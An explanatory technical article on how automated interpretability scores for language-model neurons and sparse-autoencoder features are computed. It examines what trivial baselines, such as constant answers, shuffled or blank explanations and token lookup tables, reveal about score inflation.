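# Trivial Baselines and Null Explanations in Automated Interpretability Scoring

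## How is an explanation scored, and what does a baseline replace?

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary text, what the internal parts of a language model respond to. One model, the explainer, reads passages in which a given part was active and writes an explanation, usually a sentence or less. Another model, the scorer, uses that explanation to predict where the same part will be active in other passages. The closer the predictions are to the recorded activity, the higher the explanation's score. OpenAI published the procedure in 2023, with GPT-4 in both roles, and ran it on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

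Researchers now use such scores to compare explainers, and to compare methods for finding parts worth explaining. A score alone does not show how much the explanation contributed, because the scorer could have got some answers right without it, by guessing from the text or picking up on how the test was built. Baselines are a way to measure how much the scorer could have got right anyway. To build one, a researcher removes an ingredient from the procedure, keeps the rest, and computes the score as before.

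### Features and activations

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position. Most neurons are hard to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning that they become active in several largely unrelated kinds of context.

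Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the basic form. With x for the model's activations at one token, h for the longer list and x̂ for the reconstruction:

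h = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vh + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in h. Each entry of h corresponds to one direction (a column of V), so the SAE expresses x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Scoring works the same way for neurons and SAE directions, since each yields one number per token. We use "feature" to mean either one.

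### One feature, from passages to score

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the pipeline with a real SAE feature. The first step is to run the model over a large body of text (10 million tokens in this paper) and record the feature's activation at every token. The feature is active in passages containing "will contractively return", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". It is inactive in a passage about frozen pizzas and almost everywhere else.

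Next, the explainer receives a selection of the activating passages. Paulo and colleagues give it 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens emphasised and their activation strengths listed afterwards. For the example feature, the explanation begins "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and then mentions returns and reversals.

The scorer then gets the explanation and some new passages without their activations. In the illustration, it labels three of five passages as activating ("We needed to go back-to", "The term 'regression' was" and "game species were driven") and the other two, about a baritone and about students, as non-activating. The score comes from comparing these answers with the recorded activations.

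An explanation depends on which passages the explainer sees. OpenAI's team ran the model on 50,000 passages and gave the explainer the 20 with the highest activations, according to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on the method. Paulo and colleagues, who sample more broadly, found that explanations written from the top passages alone tend to be concise and accurate about those passages but miss much of the feature's weaker activity.

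### Simulation

In OpenAI's original scoring method the scorer predicts a number for every token. This is simulation, and the simulation score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes out the version in OpenAI's released code, which pools all tokens from all test passages into one list before correlating. If aᵢ is the true activation at token i, pᵢ the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their means over the whole list, then

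r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[ Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² ]

The formula rewards high predictions on the right tokens. Suppose the test consists of the five tokens "They were forced to retreat", with true activations 0, 0, 0, 0, 8. A scorer that predicts 0, 0, 2, 0, 9 gets r = 0.975. If it puts the 9 on "forced" and the 2 on "retreat", r drops to −0.03, even though the passage is still about retreating. Doubling every prediction or adding a constant to all of them does not change r. Because pooling uses a single mean for all passages, a scorer can also raise r by predicting higher values throughout the passages where the feature is active, even if it cannot identify which token is responsible.

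Atkinson and Feucht describe a test in OpenAI's work that is more direct than correlation. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes. This test takes a lot of compute, and the team mostly used correlation after finding it a reasonable proxy.

Testing the scorer on a random sample of passages is inefficient because features fire so rarely. Paulo and colleagues put activating passages at less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for an SAE feature. At that rate, a hundred random passages have about a 1% chance of containing even one, and the correlation is undefined when every true activation is zero. Researchers therefore usually use a top-and-random set, which mixes the feature's most activating passages with randomly drawn ones. OpenAI had a second reason for doing this, as Atkinson and Feucht explain. A polysemantic neuron,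 which does several unrelated things, may have no short explanation that covers all its activity, but the method might still work on its strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues accept the mixture as a way to reduce noise in the estimate that takes little compute, but note that it introduces bias. The strongest activations make up a far larger share of the test than of the feature's ordinary behaviour.

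### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute. In a July 2024 post on open-source automated interpretability, the research group EleutherAI counted about 24,000 prompt tokens to simulate a feature on five passages, compared with about 780 for a simple yes-or-no task on five passages. The group proposed two such yes-or-no tasks.

In detection, the scorer reads each passage whole and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in it. EleutherAI's version uses 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages on which the feature is inactive. Because the scorer doesn't have to locate the activation within the passage, the misplaced prediction that ruined the correlation in the toy case would not lower the score here.

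In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked by delimiters and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In EleutherAI's original design, all 70 passages activate the feature. Of these, 50 have the right tokens marked, and 20 have the same average number of marks on wrong tokens. The topic of a passage is therefore little help, and the scorer has to attend to the marks. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features along with their explanations and scoring runs, stores fuzzing runs in which the wrong items are passages that don't activate the feature, with marks placed by a sampling routine. In those runs, the scorer can judge many items from the topic alone.

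EleutherAI wanted yes-or-no tasks partly for cost and partly for precision. Its example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, yet a scorer that marks every "stop" would still correlate well with the true activations. The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow and misses half the cases. A test with both activating and non-activating passages can in principle catch either fault, but the broad explanation loses points only if some non-activating passages contain "stop".

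The usual measure for both tasks is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating items answered "yes" + share of non-activating items answered "no")

For fuzzing, "activating" here means correctly marked. Some scoring methods grade each passage on a continuous scale instead of giving a verdict. Researchers summarize these grades with the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen activating item receives a higher grade than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Chance performance is 0.5 on both measures.

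### What a constant answer earns

The most trivial scorer gives the same answer to every item, without using the explanation or the passages. Its score is the real floor of the metric.

For simulation, the floor is zero, or strictly undefined, because a constant has no variance to correlate. For yes-or-no tasks, the floor depends on the measure and the mix of items. The Neuronpedia runs that Chen describes have 20 activating and 5 non-activating items, so always answering "yes" gives an accuracy of 20/25 = 0.80 and a balanced accuracy of ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.50. EleutherAI uses 50 activating and 20 non-activating items, for which a constant "yes" would give an accuracy of 0.71. The group reports balanced accuracy because of that imbalance.

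SAEBench does not make this correction. Its automated-interpretability score adapts detection, and Karvonen and colleagues define it as the accuracy of the judge's predictions. The test set for each feature has 14 passages: 2 with the highest activations, 2 sampled with probability proportional to activation, and 10 drawn at random. If the feature is silent in all 10 random passages, answering "no" for every passage scores 10/14, or 0.71. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which ran the benchmark on 90 SAEs, describes the judge's output as a list of the passages it predicts will activate the feature, with "None" as a permitted reply. A judge that finds no connection between the explanation and any of the passages will return "None" and get the same 0.71.

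The exact score of a constant "no" varies, because passages are labelled by their activations rather than by how they entered the set. Under the rule given by Wang and colleagues, a 21-token window counts as active if any token in it exceeds 1% of the highest activation seen in the feature's top windows. A random window can pass that threshold, and each one that does lowers the score of a constant "no" by 1/14. One setting in their study has 16,384 features with about 80 active at any token, so the average feature fires on roughly 0.5% of tokens. If firings were independent, about one random window in ten would contain one, and a constant "no" would average 0.64. Real firings tend to cluster, which leaves more windows empty and moves the average back towards 0.71. For a dense feature that is active in more than three of the ten random windows, "yes" becomes the better constant answer. The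 best constant answer never scores below 0.50, and for sparse features it scores well above that. For a sparse feature, a SAEBench score of 0.75 is therefore only slightly better than a constant answer, while a balanced accuracy of 0.75 would be halfway from chance to perfect.

### What each baseline takes away

A constant answer removes everything, while the more informative baselines remove less and differ in what they leave for the scorer to use.

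A shuffled explanation comes from another feature. It has the length and style of a normal explanation, so if a scorer still does well with it, the content can't be the reason. EleutherAI made a similar comparison in its first experiments by giving the scorer a random explanation. A blank explanation has no content to mislead the scorer, which then defaults to picking words or passages that look notable.

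Token lists keep some information about the feature. OpenAI's version, as Atkinson and Feucht describe it, is a lookup table that stores the neuron's average activation for each token. It predicts that average wherever the token occurs, without using a language model. In a variant, GPT-4 writes an explanation from the table's top entries without being shown the tokens in context.

Chen's explanation-free rules remove more than a blank explanation does, because they also discard the text. Such a rule may use only token positions, the set of marked tokens, and which passage a token belongs to. One example is "Answer yes if the middle token has a mark." Because these rules use no linguistic information, any success they have comes from how the pipeline built its items.

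Two other baselines keep the explainer, the scorer and the test format but change what is being explained. The first replaces the SAE's learned dictionary with random directions and leaves the network under study unchanged. The second replaces the trained network with an untrained one that has random weights. For instance, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) draw a network's parameters from a Gaussian distribution and then train SAEs on its activations in the ordinary way. An explanation of a random feature may be perfectly accurate, but these baselines cast doubt on the further inference that a feature is meaningful because its explanation scores well.

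| Baseline | What it takes away | What remains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled explanation | The match between explanation and feature | A normal-looking explanation of something else, and the test items | Does the score depend on having the right explanation? |
| Blank or absent explanation | The explanation itself | The test items, text included | How far does the scorer get by guessing from the passages? |
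| Token list | Everything beyond word identity | Which tokens the feature fires on | Does the explanation capture context or meaning, or only vocabulary? |
| Explanation-free rule | Explanation and text together | Positions, marks and grouping of tokens | Does the construction of the test reveal the answers? |
| Random directions | The learned dictionary | The trained network and the scoring pipeline | Does a good score show that the SAE found special directions? |
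| Random weights | The learned network | The architecture, an SAE trained on it, and the scoring pipeline | Does a good score show that the network learned what the explanation describes? |

Score inflation is the part of a score that a baseline can reach without the information the explanation gets credit for. Measuring it requires scoring the baseline and the real explanation on the same items with the same metric. If a shuffled explanation scored 0.70 on SAEBench, it would have done no better than a constant "no" on a sparse feature, and it would be reasonable to suspect the item mix. If it scored 0.70 in balanced accuracy, the item mix could not be the cause, and the next step would be to look for something in the passages or their marks that let the scorer tell them apart.

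## What does a scorer achieve with a shuffled, blank or missing explanation?

When a scorer receives an explanation that belongs to another feature, its score usually falls to about chance. This drop alone doesn't show how much the correct explanation contributed, because a wrong explanation can lower the score below what the scorer would have reached with no explanation.

### Right explanations against wrong ones

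Chen compared the two on 49 SAE features from GPT-2 small, using ordinary web text. For each feature, Chen took 64-token windows, usually five around places where the feature fires and five at random. The strongest activation could be anywhere in its window, so a scorer gained little by always guessing the same position.

The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev rated each token from 0 (unrelated to the explanation) to 9 (the strongest possible instance), and Chen used the probability-weighted average rating as the predicted activation. The mean simulation score was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The right explanation scored higher for 46 of the 49 features.

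Jev's architecture and training data are not public, but Chen repeated the test with an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using the prompt from OpenAI's original simulator, Llama scored 0.194 on the same windows with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. It clearly uses the explanations, though it gets less from them than Jev does.

The gap also appears on older data. Chen sampled 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL from OpenAI's 2023 release and gave Jev GPT-4's explanations of them, along with OpenAI's top-and-random test sets. Jev scored 0.197 with the right explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones, and it scored higher with the right explanation on 334 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4's published predictions score 0.160 on the same neurons.

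Some scorers fail the shuffled control, which is best at catching scorers that ignore their explanations. Chen tried two small open models of the same type as Jev, with 322 million and 421 million parameters, on the same 400 neurons. They scored 0.012 and 0.000 with the right explanations, and Chen could not distinguish those scores from the models' scores with shuffled explanations on a subset of 100 neurons. Jev made useful predictions from the same explanations, so the problem was with the scorers.

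The yes-or-no tasks show the same pattern. Jev's balanced accuracy in detection, on passages stored by Neuronpedia for 50 features, was 0.803 with the right explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones. Paulo and colleagues tested a "random interpretation" baseline on a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The baseline's median score was 0.51 for both fuzzing and detection, while the explanations their pipeline wrote had medians of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. For simulation, the median was −0.02 for the baseline and 0.29 for the pipeline's explanations.

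A scorer gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5 whenever its answers are unrelated to the feature, even if it doesn't give the same answer every time. If a wrong explanation leads the scorer to say "yes" to the same share q of activating and non-activating passages, the score is ½ × (q + (1 − q)) = ½.

Individual features can score far from that average. Paulo and colleagues also use an embedding score, in which a small model turns the explanation and the passages into vectors and ranks the passages by their similarity to the explanation. With random interpretations, the median is again 0.51, but the middle half of the features runs from 0.44 to 0.57. Sampling noise alone would give a range of about 0.48 to 0.54 with 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature. Some wrong explanations must therefore fit a feature's activating passages by accident, perhaps because they share a topic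 or style, while others fit the non-activating passages better, so the score from a single shuffled explanation is a poor estimate of the chance score for a particular feature.

### What a wrong explanation costs

The earlier toy passage, "They were forced to retreat", shows why a shuffled explanation can score low even when guessing scores high. The feature fires only on "retreat", and a scorer with a good explanation reached r = 0.975.

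Suppose the scorer has no explanation and guesses that the feature responds to the more striking words. It predicts 0, 0, 3, 0, 5 and, by luck, gets r = 0.83. If it instead receives another feature's explanation, "words expressing compulsion", and follows it faithfully, it predicts 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and gets r = −0.25.

The difference between the right and the shuffled score therefore has two parts:

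right − shuffled = (right − none) + (none − shuffled)

The first bracket measures how much the right explanation improves the score over guessing, and the second measures how much a wrong explanation lowers it below guessing. In the toy case, the right explanation contributes only 0.15 of the total gap of about 1.2. The second bracket can grow as the scorer gets better at following instructions, so a scorer that follows them very closely can have a shuffled score of zero even on a test that is easy to guess.

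On OpenAI's neurons, Jev scores close to zero with shuffled explanations, but a rule that uses only the order in which the test sequences are listed scores higher than Jev does with the correct explanations. Shuffling could not have revealed this, because every shuffled explanation still gives the scorer something to look for in the text.

### A scorer that never had explanations

Measuring the middle term, "none", is harder than leaving the explanation field empty. Chen shows this with a scorer trained for the purpose, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters that is much smaller than the other scorers. It reads an explanation followed by a snippet and predicts, for each token, whether the feature fires. Chen trained it on Neuronpedia's stored snippets for 360 features, used 40 more features to decide when to stop training, and tested it on another 100.

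Chen then changed the explanations at test time, and separately trained the same architecture with the explanation left blank throughout.

| Training | Explanation at test time | Simulation score | Share of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | Right | 0.526 | 100% |
| With explanations | Shuffled | about 0.16 | 31% |
| With explanations | Blank | about 0.06 | 12% |
| Without explanations | Blank | 0.438 | 83% |

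The two blank rows measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. In training, the first network's input always included an explanation before the snippet, so a blank explanation is unfamiliar input and the network predicts poorly. Its 12% shows how badly it handles a missing explanation and is little evidence of how predictable the snippets are.

The second network was trained on the snippets alone. It has no information about which feature it is predicting, so it must make the same prediction for any two features that share a snippet. It can still learn where activations tend to occur in such snippets. Position alone helps a lot, because Neuronpedia crops most of its activating examples around the strongest activation. These patterns also apply to features the network has never seen, and using them gets it 83% of the full score.

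The shuffled row falls between these. With a wrong explanation, the first network keeps 31% of its score and Jev keeps 6%. The most likely reason is that the small network only partly uses the explanation and also relies on regularities that hold for every feature, which a wrong explanation doesn't affect.

With these numbers, the sum above gives a gap of 0.36 between the right and shuffled scores. Of that gap, 0.09 is the difference between the full network and the one that never had explanations. The other 0.27, about three quarters, comes from shuffled explanations misleading the full network. Someone who saw only the first two rows of the table would attribute about 69% of the score to the explanations, but the same architecture can reach about 83% of that score without them.

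The network trained without explanations shows that a shortcut was available, but Chen's preregistered test would have missed it. To count as relying on shortcuts, the scorer had to keep at least half its score with a blank explanation and lose at least half on natural windows. It lost 63% on natural windows but kept only 12% with a blank explanation, so by the test's criteria Chen had not shown a shortcut.

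The 83% figure is limited because it comes from comparing two separately trained networks, and a stronger model than this small encoder might gain much more from the explanations. The network without explanations was also trained on activation data from 360 other features, which an ordinary language model asked to guess would not have been. Its score of 0.438 is therefore better read as an estimate of how much the snippets alone reveal about activations than as a prediction of what GPT-4 or Llama would score with an empty prompt.

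It also can't be applied to Jev's 0.331, which comes from windows where position is no longer informative. The text itself might still be informative, because some words are generally more likely than others to activate SAE features, and a scorer could learn to favour them. The matching control would be a network trained without explanations on natural windows and tested on the same 49 features.

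### Shuffling when the explanation is the thing predicted

A shuffled explanation is close to the ideal baseline for one kind of scoring, which Paulo and colleagues call intervention scoring. It measures explanations against what a feature does to the model's output instead of when the feature fires. They wanted it for features like one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of its input.

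The procedure starts from 30 short prompts for each feature. The model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature artificially increased. A scorer, here the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1, then estimates how probable the explanation is as a description of each continuation. Its prompt contains examples such as a sentence about the Great Wall of China followed by the statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of "Asia". With z for the explanation, the score is

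S = average of [ log p(z | text with the feature increased) − log p(z | normal text) ]

The second term is subtracted because some explanations are probable regardless of the text. Without the subtraction, "numbers" would score higher than "shipbuilding terms in the passive voice" just because it is a more likely phrase.

Subtraction does not remove every effect of intervention strength. A strong intervention can make the text odd or repetitive, which might raise or lower the probability of almost any explanation. It can also force the model into nearly the same output every time, which is then trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, within a 10% tolerance, and measure strength by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

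The baseline shuffles the explanations across features, separately for each layer and each strength. The generated texts stay the same, so any general effect of disturbing the model counts equally for right and wrong explanations. In the results for layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the pipeline's explanations score higher than the shuffled ones.

The objection from the previous sections is much weaker for intervention scoring. In simulation, the scorer predicts activations, which it could guess without an explanation. In intervention scoring, it evaluates the explanation itself, so the task can't be done without one, and a wrong explanation can't lower the score by spoiling a guess. Apart from whatever the explainer and scorer share, the gap therefore reflects the link between a particular feature's effect and its description. Both models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so the scorer might give a high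 score to a description that people would find unhelpful.

### Examples in place of a sentence

Another way to test what an explanation contributes is to give the evaluator examples instead. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell activating passages from non-activating ones, even if no one can put the pattern into words.

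Their main test is intruder detection. The evaluator sees five passages of 32 tokens each and has to pick out the intruder. Four passages activate the feature, while the intruder activates only other features. In those four passages the activating tokens are marked, and in the intruder about as many randomly chosen tokens are marked. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 SAE features from SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model. Their accuracy averaged 64%, rising to 78% when the activating passages came from the top tenth of the activation range. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracies on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. A handful of examples was therefore enough to recognise the pattern at least some of the time for most of these features.

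These results agree fairly well with explanation-based scores. Across the 105 features, a language model's accuracy at finding intruders correlates at 0.78 with the fuzzing score and 0.56 with the detection score. The correlations are 0.83 and 0.67 for 50 features from Gemma 2 9B, and 0.70 and 0.55 for 230 features from Pythia-160M, a small research model. The preprint version, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), reports 0.74 and 0.59, so the pattern does not depend on one run.

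The correlation of 0.78 means that a test with no explanation predicts about three fifths of the variation in fuzzing scores between features (0.78² ≈ 0.61). A high fuzzing score therefore partly reflects a feature whose examples resemble one another, so that almost any competent summary would score well. Researchers who compare explainers by their average score are measuring differences on top of this effect.

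The explanation may still add something, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. If explanations raised every feature's fuzzing score by 0.2, the correlation with intruder detection would not change. The four examples also supply a lot of information about the feature, perhaps more than a one-sentence explanation does. Paulo and Belrose's result shows that examples can stand in for an explanation, whereas Chen found that a scorer can do well with neither.

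Part of the agreement between fuzzing and intruder detection may also come from their shared format. Both show the evaluator marked tokens, and the wrong items have marks in the wrong places. Detection has no marks, and its correlation with intruder detection is lower than fuzzing's in every case. An evaluator might sometimes spot the intruder because its marks look haphazard, without comparing it with the other four.

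Another of their experiments gives some reason to suspect habits of this kind. The task was to pick the odd one out of five passages that all activated the same feature, where one came from a different part of the activation range. When the odd one out was a strong activation among weak ones, Llama 3.1 70B found it only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected by chance. It apparently tended to pick a weak-looking passage, even when the weak passages were the majority.

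Paulo and Belrose's second test dispenses with the large language model too. An embedding model turns passages into vectors, and the score depends on whether a new activating passage lies closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones. For an activating query q⁺, with N examples of each kind, the quantity is

Δ⁺ = (1/N) × [ Σᵢ cos(q⁺, eᵢ⁺) − Σᵢ cos(q⁺, eᵢ⁻) ]

where cos is the cosine similarity, eᵢ⁺ are the activating examples and eᵢ⁻ the non-activating ones. A matching quantity for non-activating queries swaps the roles, and the two together give an area under the ROC curve.

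This score has a correlation of 0.87 with fuzzing, the highest of any pair in the comparison. That figure needs some care, because the correlation was only 0.50 before Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned the embedding model. They used about 300 features from another model, all of which had scored above 0.7 in both fuzzing and detection. The embedding model therefore learned to measure similarity from features that already had high explanation-based scores.

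Comparing two explanations of the same feature gives more direct evidence that an explanation's content affects its score. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B for which the explainer wrote two different explanations, depending on which passages it had seen. One was about food, leftovers and eating, and it scored 0.89 in both detection and fuzzing. The other was a vague sentence about tokens near prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.54 in detection and 0.57 in fuzzing, barely above a random interpretation. Since the feature was the same, the difference in scores came from the wording. One example can't show how common this is, but the comparison is a good one because neither explanation tells the scorer to look for the topic of an unrelated feature.

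### Which wrong explanation?

Researchers can choose which wrong explanations to compare against, and ones that are easy to beat make the right explanation look better. The easiest to beat are drawn at random from the explanations of all features. Most SAE features are narrow, so a random explanation usually describes something that appears in none of the test passages. The scorer then answers "no" to every passage and gets 0.5. Beating this baseline shows that the explanation is related to the feature.

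An explanation from a similar feature is a harder baseline to beat. SAEs often contain groups of features that fire on related things, which researchers can find by comparing the features' directions. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A similar feature might fire on "stop" in road signs. If the non-activating passages are random, hardly any of them will contain "stop", so the road-sign explanation will score nearly as well as the first feature's own.

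A high score with a neighbouring feature's explanation would show that the explanation identifies the group of similar features but not the individual member. The score would not be inflated by guessing, since the neighbour's explanation contains real information about the feature. Paulo and colleagues note earlier findings that a significant fraction of explanations cannot distinguish highly similar features. They suggest using the neighbour's passages as counterexamples. Using its explanation tests for the same weakness, but changes the explanation instead of the passages.

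A generic sentence is the third possibility. Paulo and colleagues build one into a method called surprisal scoring, which measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict the text of a passage. For a passage x and explanation z, they compute

log p(x | z) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences")

and check whether this is larger for activating passages than for others. Boilerplate text is easy to predict under any description, and the subtraction removes that advantage. If the explanation is no better than the generic sentence, the difference is zero for every passage and the score is exactly 0.5.

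In detection, the scorer can still follow a generic sentence as a description, so if the sentence applies to every passage, the scorer will say "yes" to all of them. The balanced accuracy is again 0.5, which doesn't show how well the scorer could have guessed from the passages alone. Measuring this would require telling the scorer that the explanation is missing and asking it for its best guess.

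Real explanations can also be generic. One of the randomly selected explanations that Paulo and colleagues print is "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", which scored 0.70 and 0.57 on the two yes-or-no tasks. It could describe many features. A vague label like this can still fit when it is reassigned to another feature, so a collection with more such labels may have a higher shuffled baseline. Two SAEs can therefore have different shuffled baselines even with the same scorer and the same kind of test.

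Some stored labels contain no description. On Neuronpedia's page for feature 1950 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the explanation, written by GPT-4 Turbo, begins "There is not enough information provided to determine the behavior of neuron 4". The number 4 is presumably left over from the explainer's prompt. The page lists no known activations and no scores. The label is correct about the lack of evidence, but software that collects explanations will treat it like any other, and a shuffling procedure could assign it to a different feature as if it were an ordinary wrong explanation.

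In a 10-million-token sample, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 15% of the features per layer in their largest Gemma SAE never fired, and that 30% fired no more than 200 times. The share that never fired fell to 1% on text closer to the training data, so many of these features were inactive only on that sample. A feature with no activating passages can't receive a simulation or detection score, so it drops out of the average unless researchers report it separately. For the same reason, researchers should remove empty labels from the pool before shuffling and count them separately.

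## How much of the score does a list of tokens reach?

A list of the tokens on which a feature fires is much harder to beat than a shuffled explanation, which describes the wrong feature. The list leaves out the sentences around those tokens, so if it scores as well as a full explanation, the score doesn't reflect anything the explanation adds about context, grammar or meaning.

### OpenAI's lookup table

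OpenAI used this baseline from the start. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's usual explanations with the lookup table of average activations and with another explanation that GPT-4 wrote from the table's top tokens.

Including that extra explanation separates two effects. GPT-4 wrote both it and the usual explanation as sentences, so the difference between their scores shows what the explainer gained from seeing the tokens in context. The extra explanation and the table draw on the same information, so the difference between their scores shows the effect of turning a list into a sentence. Either could score higher, because an explanation such as "months of the year" covers months missing from the table, while a table can keep a separate number for every word.

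A table can also hold far more information than an explanation of a dozen words or so, because it can store a number for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Suppose a polysemantic neuron fires on "cat", on "Tuesday" and on semicolons. A table can represent this easily, but a short explanation probably can't. If the table scores higher on such a neuron, it may be because the neuron has no short description, rather than because GPT-4 missed one.

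The explanations' scores were not hard to match. Atkinson and Feucht describe them as generally quite low and falling with depth, and report an average of 0.147 for layer 10 neurons. OpenAI said that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly, and suggested that later layers may be harder to explain.

Bills and colleagues also used the table to find neurons that respond to more than individual words. Dan Mossing, who ran the token baselines, discovered many of the less obvious neurons by comparing neurons with these baselines, including some that respond to similes. The table gives "like" the same value in "like a stone" and "I like stones", so a neuron that depends on the difference stands out because the table predicts it badly.

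### One word with two uses

A small example shows how well a token list can score on a feature it describes incorrectly. The feature fires on "May" as a month but not as a verb, as in "May I come in?". In a 20-token test text, "May" occurs four times, twice in each use. The feature's activation is 10 on the two months and 0 on every other token. The rule "fires on May" predicts 1 at all four occurrences and 0 elsewhere.

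The mean activation is 1 and the mean prediction is 0.2. The covariance is (2 × 10 × 1)/20 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the standard deviations are 3 and 0.4, so

r = 0.8 / (3 × 0.4) = 0.67

The rule is wrong about half the occurrences of the only word it mentions, yet its correlation is higher than that of most of OpenAI's explanations. If we change only the non-activating text, so that the test text contains the two months and no verbs, the rule gets r = 1.0.

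The calculation generalises. Let π be the share of tokens on which the feature fires, always at the same strength, and let P be the rule's precision, the share of the tokens it picks out on which the feature really fires. If the rule misses no firings, then

r = √[ (P − π) / (1 − π) ]

For a rare feature, π is close to zero and r is close to √P. A rule with a precision of one half gets about 0.71, and one with a precision of one quarter still gets about 0.5. If the rule also misses some firings, r is roughly √(P × R), where R is its recall, the share of firings it catches.

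There is also a ceiling on what any token list can score. Chen proves that if a prediction has to be constant within each test sequence, the best choice is the sequence's average activation. The algebra is the same if the groups are words instead of sequences. On the text that supplied the averages, OpenAI's kind of table is therefore the best possible predictor that sees only the current token, and its correlation is

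η = √(variance between words / total variance)

In the "May" example, the total variance is 9, of which 4 is between words, so η = √(4/9) = 0.67. The simple rule already reaches this ceiling, so an explanation that scores higher on this text must use context. In practice, the averages should come from other text, because many words occur only once in a short test, and a table built from that test would just repeat the answers.

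The yes-or-no tasks have the same weakness. Suppose a detection test has some passages about the month, and a share h of the non-activating passages contain "May" as a verb. A scorer with the bare list says "yes" to every passage containing the word, so

balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + (1 − h)) = 1 − h/2

A scorer with the full explanation, "May as the name of a month", gets 1.0 for any h. Specifying the month therefore adds h/2 to the token list's score. If every non-activating passage contains the verb, this raises the score from chance to perfect. With random passages, it adds almost nothing. If the verb "May" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, 20 random passages of 32 tokens each will not contain it about 94% of the time.

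EleutherAI's original fuzzing design doesn't solve the problem, because its incorrect marks fall on other tokens in activating passages. Unless a passage contains both uses of "May" and the verb is incorrectly marked, the scorer only has to check whether "May" is marked.

### A lookup table against a graph

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compares token lists with descriptions that include context, layer by layer, in a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. The model's activation function discourages many neurons from firing at once, which makes single-purpose neurons more common. The descriptions with context are graphs of tokens, built without an explainer model.

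The method builds each neuron's graph from ten of its 20 most activating texts, each 1,024 tokens long. In each text, it finds the token with the highest activation and drops as much of the preceding text as it can while keeping at least half of that activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens with padding, one at a time, to test which ones matter. A small language model generates substitutes for the important tokens, and the method keeps those that still activate the neuron at half strength or more. The finished graph records the activating tokens and the context tokens that must precede them.

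To predict activations in new text, the method looks up each token in the graph, then works backwards to check for the required context. For one neuron in layer 4, the graph includes the phrase "category: reptiles" and a later "idae", the ending of names such as Gekkonidae. A token list would keep only the token the neuron fires on.

Foote and colleagues compared the graph with a lookup table built from the same ten texts, and tested both on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing if its activation was above half its maximum. They computed F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for each neuron and then averaged the scores.

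| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Graph: F1 | Table: precision | Table: recall | Table: F1 | Table's F1 as a share of the graph's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 74% |
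| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 73% |

The table's F1 is between two thirds and four fifths of the graph's in every layer. Its recall is always higher, because it flags every occurrence of a listed word, but its precision is lower. By the last layer, only about one in five of the tokens it flags is a real activation.

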